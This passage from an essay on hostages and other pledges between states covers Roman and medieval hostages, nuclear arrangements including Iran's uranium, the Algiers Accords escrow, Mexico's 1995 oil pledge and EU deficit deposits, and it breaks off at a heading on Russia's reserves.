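Holders did not always return hostages when they should have. After defeating the Syrian king Antiochus III, Rome made him accept limits on his forces and give hostages, most of whom Syria could replace every three years. Antiochus's son Seleucus IV later sent his own son Demetrius. By the late 160s BC, Seleucus was dead and Demetrius's young cousin was king of Syria. Demetrius twice asked the Senate to release him, arguing that it was unjust to hold him as security for his cousin, but the Senate refused both times.

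Syria had meanwhile broken the treaty by keeping forbidden warships and war elephants. Rome sent envoys to burn the ships and cripple the elephants, but did nothing to Demetrius. He had become almost worthless as a pledge, because the government in Syria was ruling on behalf of a rival branch of the family and would have been delighted for him to stay in Rome for ever. A change of government can make a hostage worthless, since someone dear to one ruler may be a threat to the next.

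Demetrius escaped in 162 BC by keeping to his usual routine, hiring a ship through an agent and letting people think he had gone hunting. He then took the Syrian throne. Walker describes the Senate's revenge as slow and indirect. The Senate encouraged a rebellious governor, recognised Demetrius only reluctantly, and later supported a rival claimant. The rival's allies defeated and killed Demetrius in 150 BC.

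The historian Polybius thought that Demetrius was in the right and that the Senate kept him because this suited Rome. Gruen doubts this explanation, since Syria was no threat to Rome and the Romans had no obvious reason to weaken it. Polybius was a friend of Demetrius and by his own account helped to plan the escape, so he was not a neutral witness. Rome had brought Polybius himself to Italy with about a thousand other Greeks after a war. He seems to belong with people who were seized, though modern writers sometimes call him a hostage, and Roos (2022) asks whether any ancient author used that word for him.

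Carthage fared worse when it gave Rome 300 hostages in 149 BC. It hoped to avoid a war but obtained no fixed conditions in return. Rome then demanded Carthage's weapons, and later told the Carthaginians to abandon their city. They decided to fight, and Rome destroyed the city three years later. Rome kept the 300 hostages in comfortable custody for the rest of their lives. Giving them up had not restrained Rome, and the risk to them did not stop Carthage from fighting once the terms amounted to its destruction.

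### Honour, display and friendship

Hostages may have been useful even though the threat to them was often weak. Thijs argues that the Romans saw a hostage as proof of the giver's *fides*, or good faith. Cotys, a Thracian king, fought for Perseus of Macedon against Rome and later pleaded that he had no choice because Perseus was holding his son. The Senate replied that giving the hostage proved he had joined Perseus willingly. It then sent the boy home without a ransom so that Cotys would feel obliged to Rome. Cotys and the Senate may both have been right, since he could have given his son to signal his support for Perseus and then been deterred from leaving because Perseus held the boy.

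Olsson (2019), in *The Hostages of the Northmen*, treats giving hostages in the Viking Age as a peacemaking ritual, often performed alongside the swearing of oaths. He thinks it gave the defeated as well as the victors a chance to influence the negotiations. Some hostages died or were severely punished, while others lived well. Olsson also examines how a new Swedish king toured his provinces and received hostages from the local people. According to a medieval list of kings, Ragnvald rode into Västergötland in about 1130 without taking hostages, and the inhabitants killed him for the disrespect he had shown them. Riding without hostages had also left him without the protection they were supposed to provide.

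Rulers could use hostages to show their own subjects who was in charge. Bennett and Weikert give the example of William the Conqueror, who took leading Englishmen on a tour of his lands in France soon after his coronation, when most of England was still unconquered. King John likewise displayed his Scottish hostages at a feast in 1213. Thijs thinks that Roman generals also valued hostages partly as evidence of their own success. If he is right, rulers and generals would have wanted hostages whether or not hostages secured treaties, so the long survival of the practice is weaker evidence that it secured them than Walker supposes.

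A hostage might also come to like the holder. In *The Lives of Hostages and Their Influence on the Conversion and Acculturation*, Kaljusaar argues that young hostages from thirteenth-century Livonia and Prussia may have helped spread the crusaders' religion and customs when they went home. The holder's influence could therefore continue after it had returned the hostage and could no longer threaten them.

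Such friendships could be dangerous for the hostage. Another Demetrius, the younger son of Philip V of Macedon, spent about six years in Rome as a boy, until Rome sent him home early to reward his father's help in a war. The Senate later did Demetrius a personal favour by dismissing complaints against Philip, and Roman envoys flattered him and hinted that he should be the next king. His brother accused him of treason, and Philip had him killed. Walker suspects that Rome was deliberately stirring up trouble in the family. Thijs doubts that Rome planned to use him this way when it took him, and thinks it noticed his usefulness only later.

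### The end of the practice

Some medieval negotiators were already looking for other guarantees. When the English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215, they asked for no hostages, although he had taken many from them. Instead, the charter set up a council of 25 barons to hold him to its terms. Bennett and Weikert see this as an early sign of a move away from hostages, though John soon broke his word and rulers went on using hostages for centuries.

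The Earl of Sussex and Lord Cathcart, whom Britain sent to France in 1748, were among the last hostages that a European state gave to guarantee a treaty. Britain returned Cape Breton in the summer of 1749, as it had promised, and the hostages went home. Nobody found out what France would have done if Britain had kept the island. Britain wanted the peace to last, so it would probably have returned the island even without giving hostages.

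Hostage-giving had survived centuries in which hostages were rarely executed, so it probably did not end simply because the states holding them became too humane. Changes in how states were governed may have mattered more. A medieval king who broke a treaty risked his own son, but by the eighteenth century ministers made many of the decisions, and the handover of two noblemen from other families gave them little personal reason to keep a promise. States also had permanent embassies to reassure each other and could offer money or territory as security.

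International law has since banned hostage-taking. Armies had continued to seize civilians to keep occupied populations quiet, and during the Second World War German forces killed many of them. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 prohibits taking hostages in war. A 1979 United Nations convention requires states to treat hostage-taking as a serious crime, and defines it as seizing or detaining someone and threatening to kill, injure or continue to detain them in order to compel a third party to do something.

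These rules are aimed at people who seize hostages, and the 1979 convention does not mention hostages who volunteer under a treaty. But the mildest penalty holders used after a breach was continued detention, which even Vattel allowed. If a minister's daughter agreed to live abroad as a guarantee, and the host government refused to let her leave after her father's government broke its word, the refusal would probably meet the definition of hostage-taking, and her earlier consent would be a poor defence.

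A government that obeys the law would therefore almost certainly not punish its hostages, and the state giving them would know this in advance. A government willing to break the law could make a more believable threat, but few states would trust it with their citizens. People can still live in a rival country as students or diplomats, and may do some good there, but they are free to leave in a crisis. Under Cold War proposals to exchange citizens, the danger to the hostages would have come from their own country's missiles, so nobody would have needed to punish them.

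## Nuclear materials, plants and populations as pledges

A state that hands over its uranium gives up some of its ability to build a bomb, which makes its promise harder to break, whereas a medieval king who gave up his son as a hostage could break his promise as easily as before. Since 1946 governments have considered several ways to put nuclear plants and materials beyond any one state's control, and strategists have described whole populations as hostages.

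### Spreading atomic plants among rivals

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a board of consultants, led by the public administrator David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control them. Their answer, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, came out that March. It rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors, arguing that countries would still run dangerous plants in rivalry with one another.

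*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could run safer reactors under licence. The report argues that this would make cheating much easier to spot. Inspectors would not have to work out whether a country's uranium mine was for peaceful purposes, because any mine not run by the Authority would be illegal. The report also judged that no country could hide the whole effort from mine to bomb.

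The plan gave the Authority no army, so a government could seize the plants on its own soil. The consultants proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says a seizure would then be "a clear signal of warlike intent", and other countries could respond by taking over the plants on their own soil and preparing for atomic war.

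A hypothetical example shows why both the warning and the balance matter. Suppose four countries each have a plant that can make material for 12 bombs a year. If one country seizes its plant and the others take two months to respond, it leads by two bombs. After that, the others can together make three bombs for each one it makes. If that country instead had all four plants and the others needed five years to build their own, it could make 240 bombs before they had any.

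These plants are a pledge only in a loose sense, since nobody returns them when a promise has been kept. Each country that agreed to let plants be built abroad would give its rivals a way to arm against it. The penalty for a breach would be fairly believable, because a country can seize a plant on its own territory much more easily than it can invade the offender. But the penalty would work by letting every country arm, so the plan would have spread the means of coercion among them without replacing those means.

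Equal numbers of plants would not have made countries equally safe either. A country with experienced bomb designers could use a seized plant sooner than one without them, and a country with no plant would have to rely on friendly countries. The consultants also hoped to "denature" the fuel the Authority would lease out, so that it would be hard to use in weapons. They were too optimistic, since bomb designers can use plutonium from ordinary power reactors.

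### Why the plan failed

The balance would have existed only after a transition lasting years. Until then, the plants would stay in the United States, and the consultants reassured American readers that their country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan broke down. That advantage gave the Soviet Union good reason to be wary. The Authority would first take control of raw materials, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign geologists and give up its uranium while the United States still had its bombs.

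The consultants saw that the order of the steps might decide whether countries accepted the plan, but they left that order to negotiators. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no state should be able to veto them. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and settle the details of control later. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

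This was a commitment problem. Neither the United States, if it disarmed first, nor the Soviet Union, if it opened up first, could be sure that the other would then accept control or disarm in turn. Britain had given two noblemen as hostages to deal with a similar problem in 1748, but Baruch offered no pledge that the United States would finish what it started.

A better schedule might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945 and might have refused to stop it on any terms. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

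### Cities as hostages

Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the balance of terror, in which two countries can destroy each other's cities, was a modern version of the exchange of hostages. An ancient ruler needed physical possession of a hostage to threaten him, but a government with long-range missiles can threaten people while they are still in their own country.

If cities are hostages, some common ideas about which weapons are defensive are wrong. A missile that can hit only cities is useless for a surprise attack because it leaves the victim's missiles intact. Protecting one's own cities is more alarming than protecting one's own missiles, because it takes the hostages out of the other side's reach. Protecting missiles is reassuring because it lets a country wait and retaliate later.

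Suppose the Soviet Union has 1,000 missiles and the United States can intercept 100. If the Soviet Union attacks first, 900 get through and the defence makes little difference. But the defence could be valuable if the United States attacks first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, because it may then be able to intercept most of the remaining 100.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 kept the cities exposed by barring the United States and the Soviet Union from building a missile defence of their whole territory. Each could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. In 1974 they reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, while the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut the site down after a few months of operation.

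It isn't clear that both governments thought of their cities as hostages. The Soviet Union went on building shelters, and both sides had more ordinary reasons to sign, since missile defences were expensive and did not work very well. The idea also had critics in the United States, including the strategist Fred Iklé, who complained in 1973 that preventing war this way depended on threatening the mass killing of hostages, which people had condemned since the Dark Ages.

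The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build defences against smaller arsenals such as North Korea's. It forfeited nothing because it gave the required notice and its new defences could stop only a small part of a Russian attack. Vladimir Putin later cited the withdrawal as a reason for developing new Russian weapons.

### Why exposure to attack is different from custody

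The holder of a pledge can punish a breach just by keeping the pledge, but a government that punishes one by destroying a city must kill enormous numbers of people and will probably lose cities of its own in return. In the size condition, $H$ is enormous, but $q$, the chance that forfeiture follows a breach, may be tiny for anything short of a nuclear attack. Nobody would believe a threat to destroy Leningrad because the Soviet Union had turned away an inspector. A deposit of money could secure a minor promise like this, because the holder's threat to keep the money would be believable.

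Even after a nuclear attack, a government might see no point in retaliating, much as King Stephen had nothing to gain from killing William Marshal. Submarines and hardened silos ensure only that it is able to retaliate. Still, few attackers would want to rely on its restraint.

Cities also cannot be returned like other pledges. If two countries settle their quarrel, each can stop aiming missiles at the other's cities, but it can aim them again within minutes. In most cases no government offered its cities as a pledge, and they became vulnerable because the other side built missiles. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did add an element of consent, since each government agreed not to build a national defence that would protect its cities. Such a defence would have taken years to build, and each side could watch by satellite for the large radars and launch sites it required.

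The absence of a nuclear war since 1945 is weak evidence that pledges work. The threat of retaliation may have prevented one, but it may also be that neither side much wanted to attack, or that both were lucky. If the threat did work, it was a form of coercion, not a substitute for it.

### Exchanging citizens

In the 1980s the American anthropologist J. Kenneth Smail proposed an arrangement closer to traditional hostage-giving, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would each send large numbers of their citizens to live in the other country. A government that launched a nuclear attack would then kill some of its own people.

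The exchange avoids the main weakness of both medieval hostages and exposed cities, because the attack itself forfeits the pledge. It would matter most if a government thought it could escape retaliation by destroying nearly all of its rival's missiles, since it would still lose the citizens it had sent. If the government already expected to lose tens of millions of people at home, the risk to several hundred thousand more abroad would change its calculation very little. Smail also hoped that the exchange would build trust, and living among the other side's citizens might have done so even if the deterrent was weak.

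The strength of the guarantee would have depended on who was sent. The Soviet government had let millions of its own people die under Stalin, and an equally ruthless successor might have sent people he could spare. The children of senior officials would have been a better guarantee, for the same reason that medieval hostage-holders wanted the eldest son. But democracies cannot order officials' children to move abroad, so the two sides might have found it hard to send hostages of equal value. An attacker might also spare many of its own citizens in the target country by aiming at remote missile silos.

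The hardest problem would arise in a crisis. If the visitors were free to leave, a government planning an attack could call them home first. This would give some warning, but a government with no such plan might do the same out of fear and make war more likely. If the host stopped the visitors from leaving in order to put pressure on their government, that would now probably count as hostage-taking under the 1979 convention. Neither government adopted the idea, so there is no record of how it would have worked.

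### Iran's uranium, in Turkey and in Russia

Uranium can be held in custody, and Iran once agreed to deposit some of its own abroad. About 0.7% of natural uranium is the type that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises this share to 3–5% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. In 2009 Iran needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. The United States, Russia, France and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, offered to supply it if Iran sent 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium abroad. Iran feared it would send the uranium and never get the fuel.

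Barack Obama described a possible solution in a letter to Brazil's president in April 2010, in which Turkey would hold the uranium "in escrow" until the fuel arrived. Iran agreed to a similar arrangement with Turkey and Brazil in the Tehran Declaration of May 2010. Iran would deposit the 1,200 kg in Turkey within a month of a final agreement and receive 120 kg of reactor fuel within a year. The uranium would remain Iran's property, and Iran and the IAEA could send observers to monitor it. If the other side broke the terms, Turkey would return the uranium at Iran's request.

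The deposit mainly protected Iran, because it secured the promise to deliver the fuel. It did much less to secure a promise by Iran not to build a bomb. The declaration had no rule for forfeiting the uranium and named no one to decide whether Iran was entitled to ask for it back.

The United States and its partners turned the deal down, and the Security Council imposed new sanctions in June 2010 over the objections of Turkey and Brazil. One reason was that Iran's stockpile had grown, which made the fixed deposit of 1,200 kg too small within months. In the autumn of 2009, that amount was about 70% of Iran's low-enriched uranium, and the rest would not have been enough for a bomb. By May 2010 it was only about half, and Iran could have made a bomb from the rest by enriching it further. Iran had also begun enriching some uranium to nearly 20% and meant to continue.

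Under the nuclear deal of 2015, Iran sent Russia more than 11 tons of uranium enriched to levels of up to 20%, according to the newspaper To Vima. For 15 years, Iran was to keep less than 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67%. Iran received natural uranium in exchange and had no right to get the enriched material back, so Russia was a buyer rather than a custodian.

The sale meant Iran would need longer to build a bomb, but it did nothing to keep the United States in the deal. When Donald Trump withdrew in 2018, Iran could not recover its uranium. It kept to the limits for about another year before starting to exceed them. If Russia had been holding the 11 tons in escrow, with an obligation to return them if the United States withdrew, the United States would have had something to lose by leaving. It's hard to know whether this would have changed Trump's mind, since he already thought the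 deal was bad.

### The dispute in 2026

The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% (Murphy, 2026, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). This was enough for about 11 weapons if Iran enriched it further. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and they attacked again on 28 February 2026.

Shortly before the second attack, Iran refused to export its highly enriched uranium but offered to dilute it to 20% or less under IAEA supervision, according to Firstpost's *Iran refuses to export highly enriched uranium, but offers to reduce purity* (2026). The United States wanted the uranium out of the country. Trump announced in April that Iran had agreed to hand it to the United States, but Iran denied this within hours. He also threatened to send troops to seize it, which would not have made it a pledge.

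In May the Wall Street Journal reported an Iranian offer that resembled the Tehran Declaration. According to AFP's summary in *Iran laid out counterproposal to US over enriched uranium* (2026), Iran would dilute some of its highly enriched uranium and send the rest to a third country, which would return it if the talks failed or the United States later quit. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Rejects New Iran Peace Offer as ‘Totally Unacceptable’* (2026) reports that Iran disputed this account and that Trump rejected Iran's proposals as a whole.

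If the offer was real, the same uranium would have secured promises by both sides. Iran would have lost it by cheating, and would have got it back if the United States walked away. But the two governments would have had to agree on a custodian. Iranian officials objected to any deal that gave the uranium to the United States. *What will happen to Iran's nuclear material?* (Kasraie and Janjevic, 2026) reports that Putin offered to store it in Russia. Trump was not comfortable with either Russia or China taking it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Experts also suggested Kazakhstan, where the IAEA controls a bank of low-enriched uranium for power reactors.

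Even a neutral custodian might have been unable to keep its promise to return the uranium. It would have had to return it just as a deal was collapsing, when the United States and Israel would be most afraid of an Iranian bomb. They would press the custodian to keep the uranium and might well attack the shipment. Diluted uranium would be safer to return, but it would give the United States less reason to stay in the deal.

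The main proposals would have left Iran in very different positions if the United States had later quit:

| Proposal | Who has the uranium? | What Iran has if the United States quits |
|---|---|---|
| Storage abroad with a right of return | A third country | The original uranium, if the custodian returns it |
| Dilution inside Iran | Iran, under inspection | Uranium that needs further enrichment before use in a bomb |
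| Handover to the United States | The United States | Only the payment or sanctions relief it has already received |

*MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes a June memorandum under which the United States and Iran would agree on a way to dispose of the stockpile, with dilution on site under IAEA supervision as the minimum. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, had argued for dilution two days earlier in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* (2026). Davenport says that diluting the uranium to below 5% enrichment would remove the near-term danger, and that Iran could then sell it, send it to Kazakhstan or store it above ground under constant supervision. Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator, thought that the highly enriched uranium had to leave Iran.

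With dilution, neither side needs to trust a foreign custodian. But the exchange in the memorandum was lopsided. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that the memorandum would waive American sanctions without permanently ending them. The United States could reinstate them with a signature, while Iran would need working centrifuges and time to enrich its uranium again.

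The agreement did not last. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says that fighting resumed 15 days later, and by July Washington was again demanding that Iran hand over its enriched uranium, according to i24NEWS's *US says no Iran deal without enriched uranium handover* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reports that in November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said Iran "will not remove a single atom" of enriched material and had told Moscow so. The latest reports before December, summarised in webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026), describe a deadlock. Washington wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate the stockpile and not resume enrichment. Araghchi is willing to negotiate over the 60% uranium but rules out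 sending it abroad.

Nobody outside Iran can say how much of the uranium is left, so any deposit would be hard to check. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors have not been allowed into the bombed sites since June 2025 and that Iran has not said what happened to the stockpile. A weapon takes about 40 kg, so Iran could hand over 400 kg, claim that the bombing destroyed the rest, and keep enough for one bomb. Inspectors could test such a claim by looking for traces of uranium where Iran says the containers broke open, but only if Iran lets them in.

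Dilution would be less reassuring if Iran had a hidden plant where it could enrich the uranium again. The IAEA does not know the exact location or status of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the 2025 bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has said it will allow inspections again only as part of a wider agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

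### When the pledge also disarms the giver

A state that deposits its uranium abroad has already carried out part of its promise, so the pledge can be effective even if the state does not mind losing the uranium. Suppose a government would gain 10 by racing to build a bomb with uranium at home. If the uranium is abroad and starting again would give the government only a 40% chance of success, its expected gain falls to 4. Any other pledge then has to outweigh a gain of 4 instead of 10. Pledging money in a bank account does not reduce the gain in this way, because the government can still use its uranium to build the bomb.

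A state that pledges nuclear materials or plants also hands over a means of growing stronger, which slows the shift in power. A deposit of money, by contrast, may become too small as its giver grows stronger. The effect of a nuclear pledge is limited because the state keeps its knowledge. The consultants of 1946 recognised that nobody could take back atomic secrets once the United States had shared them. Davenport makes a similar point about Iran, which could rebuild quickly even if it dismantled all its enrichment plants.

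The disadvantage for the giver is that it may become easier to attack. Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, reportedly believes that sending the uranium abroad would leave the country more vulnerable (Davenport and Rostampour, 2026, *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*). Libya is an uncomfortable precedent. It gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 and 2004, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. But keeping the uranium at home did not protect Iran from attack in 2025 or 2026, and the attackers cited its nuclear progress as a reason for the 2025 bombing. A stockpile close to weapons grade may provoke an attack without doing much to deter one.

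The holder also has a reason not to return the pledge. As with the pledged warship, the United States would be glad if Iran never got its uranium back, even if the United States had no use for the material. Having a third party hold the pledge can reduce the temptation to keep it, but only if the giver's rivals let the third party return it.

Destroying the capability means that nobody has to hold it in custody, but it also leaves the giver with nothing to forfeit later. After Iran shipped its uranium to Russia, it had no deposit to lose if it began enriching again. Its main reasons to comply were sanctions relief and the threat that UN sanctions would return. Disposing of a stockpile can therefore secure a promise about existing material, but a promise not to make more needs a separate guarantee.

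## Money pledged by states and money frozen by others

Money can secure almost any promise, including a promise not to build something, and both sides can easily agree on its value. But it is also the pledge that a holder is most likely to want for itself. Governments have seldom pledged money to secure promises to one another. They have more often frozen money that a rival held in their banks for other reasons. In one important case, the same money was first frozen and later pledged.

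### An escrow for 52 Americans

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took hostages, and ten days later the United States froze Iran's assets in American banks. Neither the hostages nor the money was a pledge, because nobody had handed them over to secure a promise. By the end of 1980 both governments wanted an exchange, but each feared that if it released what it held, the other would not do the same.

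The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), the main text of the Algiers Accords, set out the exchange step by step, with Algeria as go-between. The United States would move cash, gold and securities worth $7.955 billion into accounts in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once the central bank confirmed that the money had arrived, Iran had to free the 52 Americans it held. Once Algeria certified that they had safely left Iran, the central bank had to release the money.

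Until then, either side could call off the deal on 72 hours' notice. The money would go back to the United States if Iran called it off, or if the United States gave notice and the captives were still in Iran when it expired. Neither side could end up with both the people and the money unless Algeria cheated.

The Americans flew out on 20 January 1981, the day after the accords. Iran received only about $2.87 billion of the money directly. Another $3.667 billion repaid loans from groups of banks, and $1.418 billion stayed in escrow to cover disputed debts.

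This escrow was an easy case. The trigger was the departure of an aircraft, which nobody could mistake or hide, and the custodian had to stay honest for only a few hours, too short a time for a shift in power to upset the bargain.

### The security account in the Netherlands

The accords also addressed lawsuits by American companies against Iran over seized property and unpaid contracts. Some of the companies had court orders tying up Iranian assets. The United States agreed to end the lawsuits and send the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague, with three judges appointed by each government and three chosen by those six. The companies lost their hold on Iran's assets, so they needed some other assurance that Iran would pay.

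Iran used a security account to guarantee payment of awards made against it by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. According to the tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000), the United States transferred $2.038 billion of Iranian money in August 1981 to the N.V. Settlement Bank, a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank. The Settlement Bank put $1 billion in the security account and sent the rest to Iran. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to refill it promptly to that level. Once the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award against it, Iran would get back whatever remained.

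Iran consented to the account under pressure, since it was bargaining for money that the United States had already frozen, but it seems to have come up with much of the scheme itself. In December 1980 it offered to deposit $1 billion with Algeria as a guarantee that would never drop below $500 million. Iran's chief negotiator later described the account as a voluntary gesture, while an American lawyer who helped draft the accords testified that the United States had asked for security.

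Neither government could take money out on its own. An exchange of notes between Iran and the Netherlands, published in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad as *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1981), put the account in the name of Algeria's central bank as escrow agent. It also barred courts in both countries from seizing the funds, so a creditor with an unrelated claim on Iran could not collect from them there.

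Money left the account only to pay a tribunal award or an approved settlement. In October 1992, for example, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1992) recorded a settlement that gave Sun Company, an American oil firm, $130.45 million. The judges sent the settlement to the tribunal's president, who was to notify the escrow agent. The payment required no further decision by Iran, and Iran could not stop it.

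The United States and Iran disagreed about the interest on the security account. The United States wanted it added to the account, and Iran wanted it back. In 1982 the tribunal kept the interest in a separate account, from which Iran could refill the security account.

Secretary of State John Kerry said in a 2016 statement, reproduced in USIP's *US-Iran Financial Settlement Controversy*, that the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal had resolved all of the roughly 4,700 private American claims, and that American citizens and companies had received more than $2.5 billion as a result. A lump-sum settlement in 1990 covered the smallest claims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs* lists 1,066 awards on 3,066 of these claims, with a fund of about $57.8 million to pay them.

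Iran and the United States detested each other throughout this period. In 1984 two of Iran's judges physically attacked a Swedish colleague at the tribunal, and Iran eventually replaced them. The payments continued anyway, probably because the money was already in Amsterdam and could be released without Iran's goodwill.

### When Iran stopped refilling the account

For years Iran topped up the account after large awards. On 5 November 1992 a series of large payments reduced the balance to about $253.6 million, and this time Iran did not restore it to $500 million. The United States took the matter to the tribunal in September 1993.

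Iran argued that the account already held more than enough, because by the 1999 hearing only two private claims remained, worth at most $62 million before interest. It also cited its war with Iraq, low oil prices and American attacks on its oil platforms. The United States replied that a fixed minimum meant nobody had to guess how pending cases would end, and that Iran was ignoring a large American counterclaim.

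In December 2000, more than eight years after the balance fell, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal found Iran in breach. The judges reasoned that the two governments could have written a guarantee that shrank as the claims did if they had wanted one. But the judges refused to order Iran to pay, because they expected it to comply now that they had settled the legal question. They also rejected a request by the United States to pay any future awards it owed Iran into the account until the balance recovered.

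Iran still did not pay, so the United States returned to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal and asked it to suspend Iran's own claims until Iran paid. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the judges "requested" Iran to refill the account but admitted that they had no power to enforce their decisions. They would not suspend Iran's claims, because the accords had set up the tribunal to decide them.

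The account secured Iran's promise to pay awards, but nothing secured its promise to refill the account. The American proposals would have secured that second promise by putting at risk either the awards Iran hoped to win or its chance of a hearing. A treaty that relies on top-ups should probably say what a state loses if it misses one.

The breach did little practical harm. In 1996 the two governments settled some other cases, and the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996) recorded their agreement to move the balance of another escrow account into this one. Iran also promised to add money if an award required it, and by 2003 it could say that no private American award remained unpaid. The treaty's main flaw may have been that it required the same $500 million for a handful of claims as for thousands. If the required balance had fallen as claims were resolved, Iran would have had less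 reason to break the rule. A missed top-up would matter much more in a security treaty, where the danger may grow over time.

The United States returned money under the accords too. In 1987 the tribunal ordered it to return the money it no longer needed in an account for repaying Iran's bank loans. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Return $454 Million in Iran Funds* reports that the United States agreed to send about $454 million of the $520 million in the account and keep $66 million for remaining creditors. The United States could easily have found an excuse to keep the money, since pro-Iranian groups were holding American hostages in Lebanon at the time. The State Department had to deny that the payment was a ransom.

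The accords are good evidence that escrow can make two hostile states pay their debts, but much weaker evidence that it can keep the peace. In the first clause, the United States promised not to intervene in Iran's affairs, but it deposited nothing to secure this promise. Iran therefore had no deposit to claim when it later accused the United States of breaking the promise.

### Mexico's oil receipts in New York

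Mexico put up a different kind of financial pledge in 1995. It had devalued the peso in December 1994 and was running out of dollars to repay its debts. The United States offered it up to $20 billion as part of an international rescue of about $50 billion. Congress was unwilling to vote for the loan, so President Clinton used a Treasury fund that didn't require congressional approval. Treasury officials still had to show a reliable way of getting the money back.

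Mexico secured its debt to the US Treasury with its oil income. Foreign customers of the state oil company, Pemex, were instructed to pay for their oil through an account of Mexico's central bank at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and Mexico could not cancel these instructions on its own. While Mexico kept up its repayments, the money passed straight through to it. If it defaulted, the Treasury could take what it was owed from the money passing through the account.

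This differed from a deposit, as a rough calculation shows. Mexico was earning around $8 billion a year from oil exports, or some $22 million a day, and it borrowed between $12 billion and $13 billion from the United States. If each payment spent a day in New York, the account held less than a five-hundredth of the debt. The Treasury would have had to take every payment for about a year and a half to recover the full debt.

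This arrangement largely removed the holder's temptation to keep the money without a default. If the United States had done so, it would have gained a few days' receipts before Mexico found another way to collect them. But this also weakened the pledge after a real default, when Mexico would have had just as much reason to send its oil elsewhere. Mexico was constrained by its contracts and by having most of its customers in the United States, within reach of American courts. The pledge therefore relied on the law of the holder's country, and a state that did not trust that law would have been unwise to give such a pledge.

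Mexico repaid the last of the loan in January 1997, more than three years early. The US Treasury never had to take any oil money and made more than $500 million from interest and fees. But the oil account was not the only reason Mexico repaid. Mexico needed to borrow from private investors again and had strong reasons to stay on good terms with the United States, its largest trading partner. Many Mexicans also found the arrangement humiliating, since the country had nationalised its oil in 1938 and regarded it as a symbol of independence. An embarrassing pledge may give a state an extra reason to repay a loan quickly, though it may also make the state reluctant to borrow.

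### Deposits that no euro country has had to make

European Union members are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. If a euro country persistently fails to do so, the EU treaty allows the Council, in which national ministers vote, to make it hand over a deposit, without interest, until it corrects the problem. A 2011 law set the deposit at 0.2% of GDP, or €2 billion for an economy of €1 trillion. If the country still did nothing, the deposit could become a fine.

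The law's drafters knew that ministers dislike punishing each other. In 2003 the Council had suspended its proceedings against France and Germany when both were breaking the rules. The 2011 law therefore reversed the usual voting. A penalty recommended by the European Commission, the Union's executive, would take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it within ten days.

In 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough about their deficits, which meant they could be fined. The Commission recommended a fine of zero, and the ministers accepted. The new voting rule made no difference because the Commission officials who were supposed to start the process were as reluctant as the ministers. No euro country seems ever to have had to lodge one of these deposits, although France and Italy have been under the deficit procedure since 2024.

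The Union has been more willing to fine states for false figures than for deficits. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018 because regional authorities had misreported their finances. These fines were small and depended on a question of fact. A fine for a deficit would have been far larger and would have made the deficit worse. It would also have required the judges to say that an elected government should have cut spending or raised taxes.

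The chance of forfeiture here is so close to zero that, by the size condition, a deposit of 0.2% of GDP is far too small to deter a government. Even a friendly union with elaborate voting rules has been unwilling to demand deposits, so a treaty between rivals should not make forfeiture depend on a vote among its members. Rivals would be less lenient with one another, but also more likely to vote for their own side.

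### Russia's reserves at Euroclear

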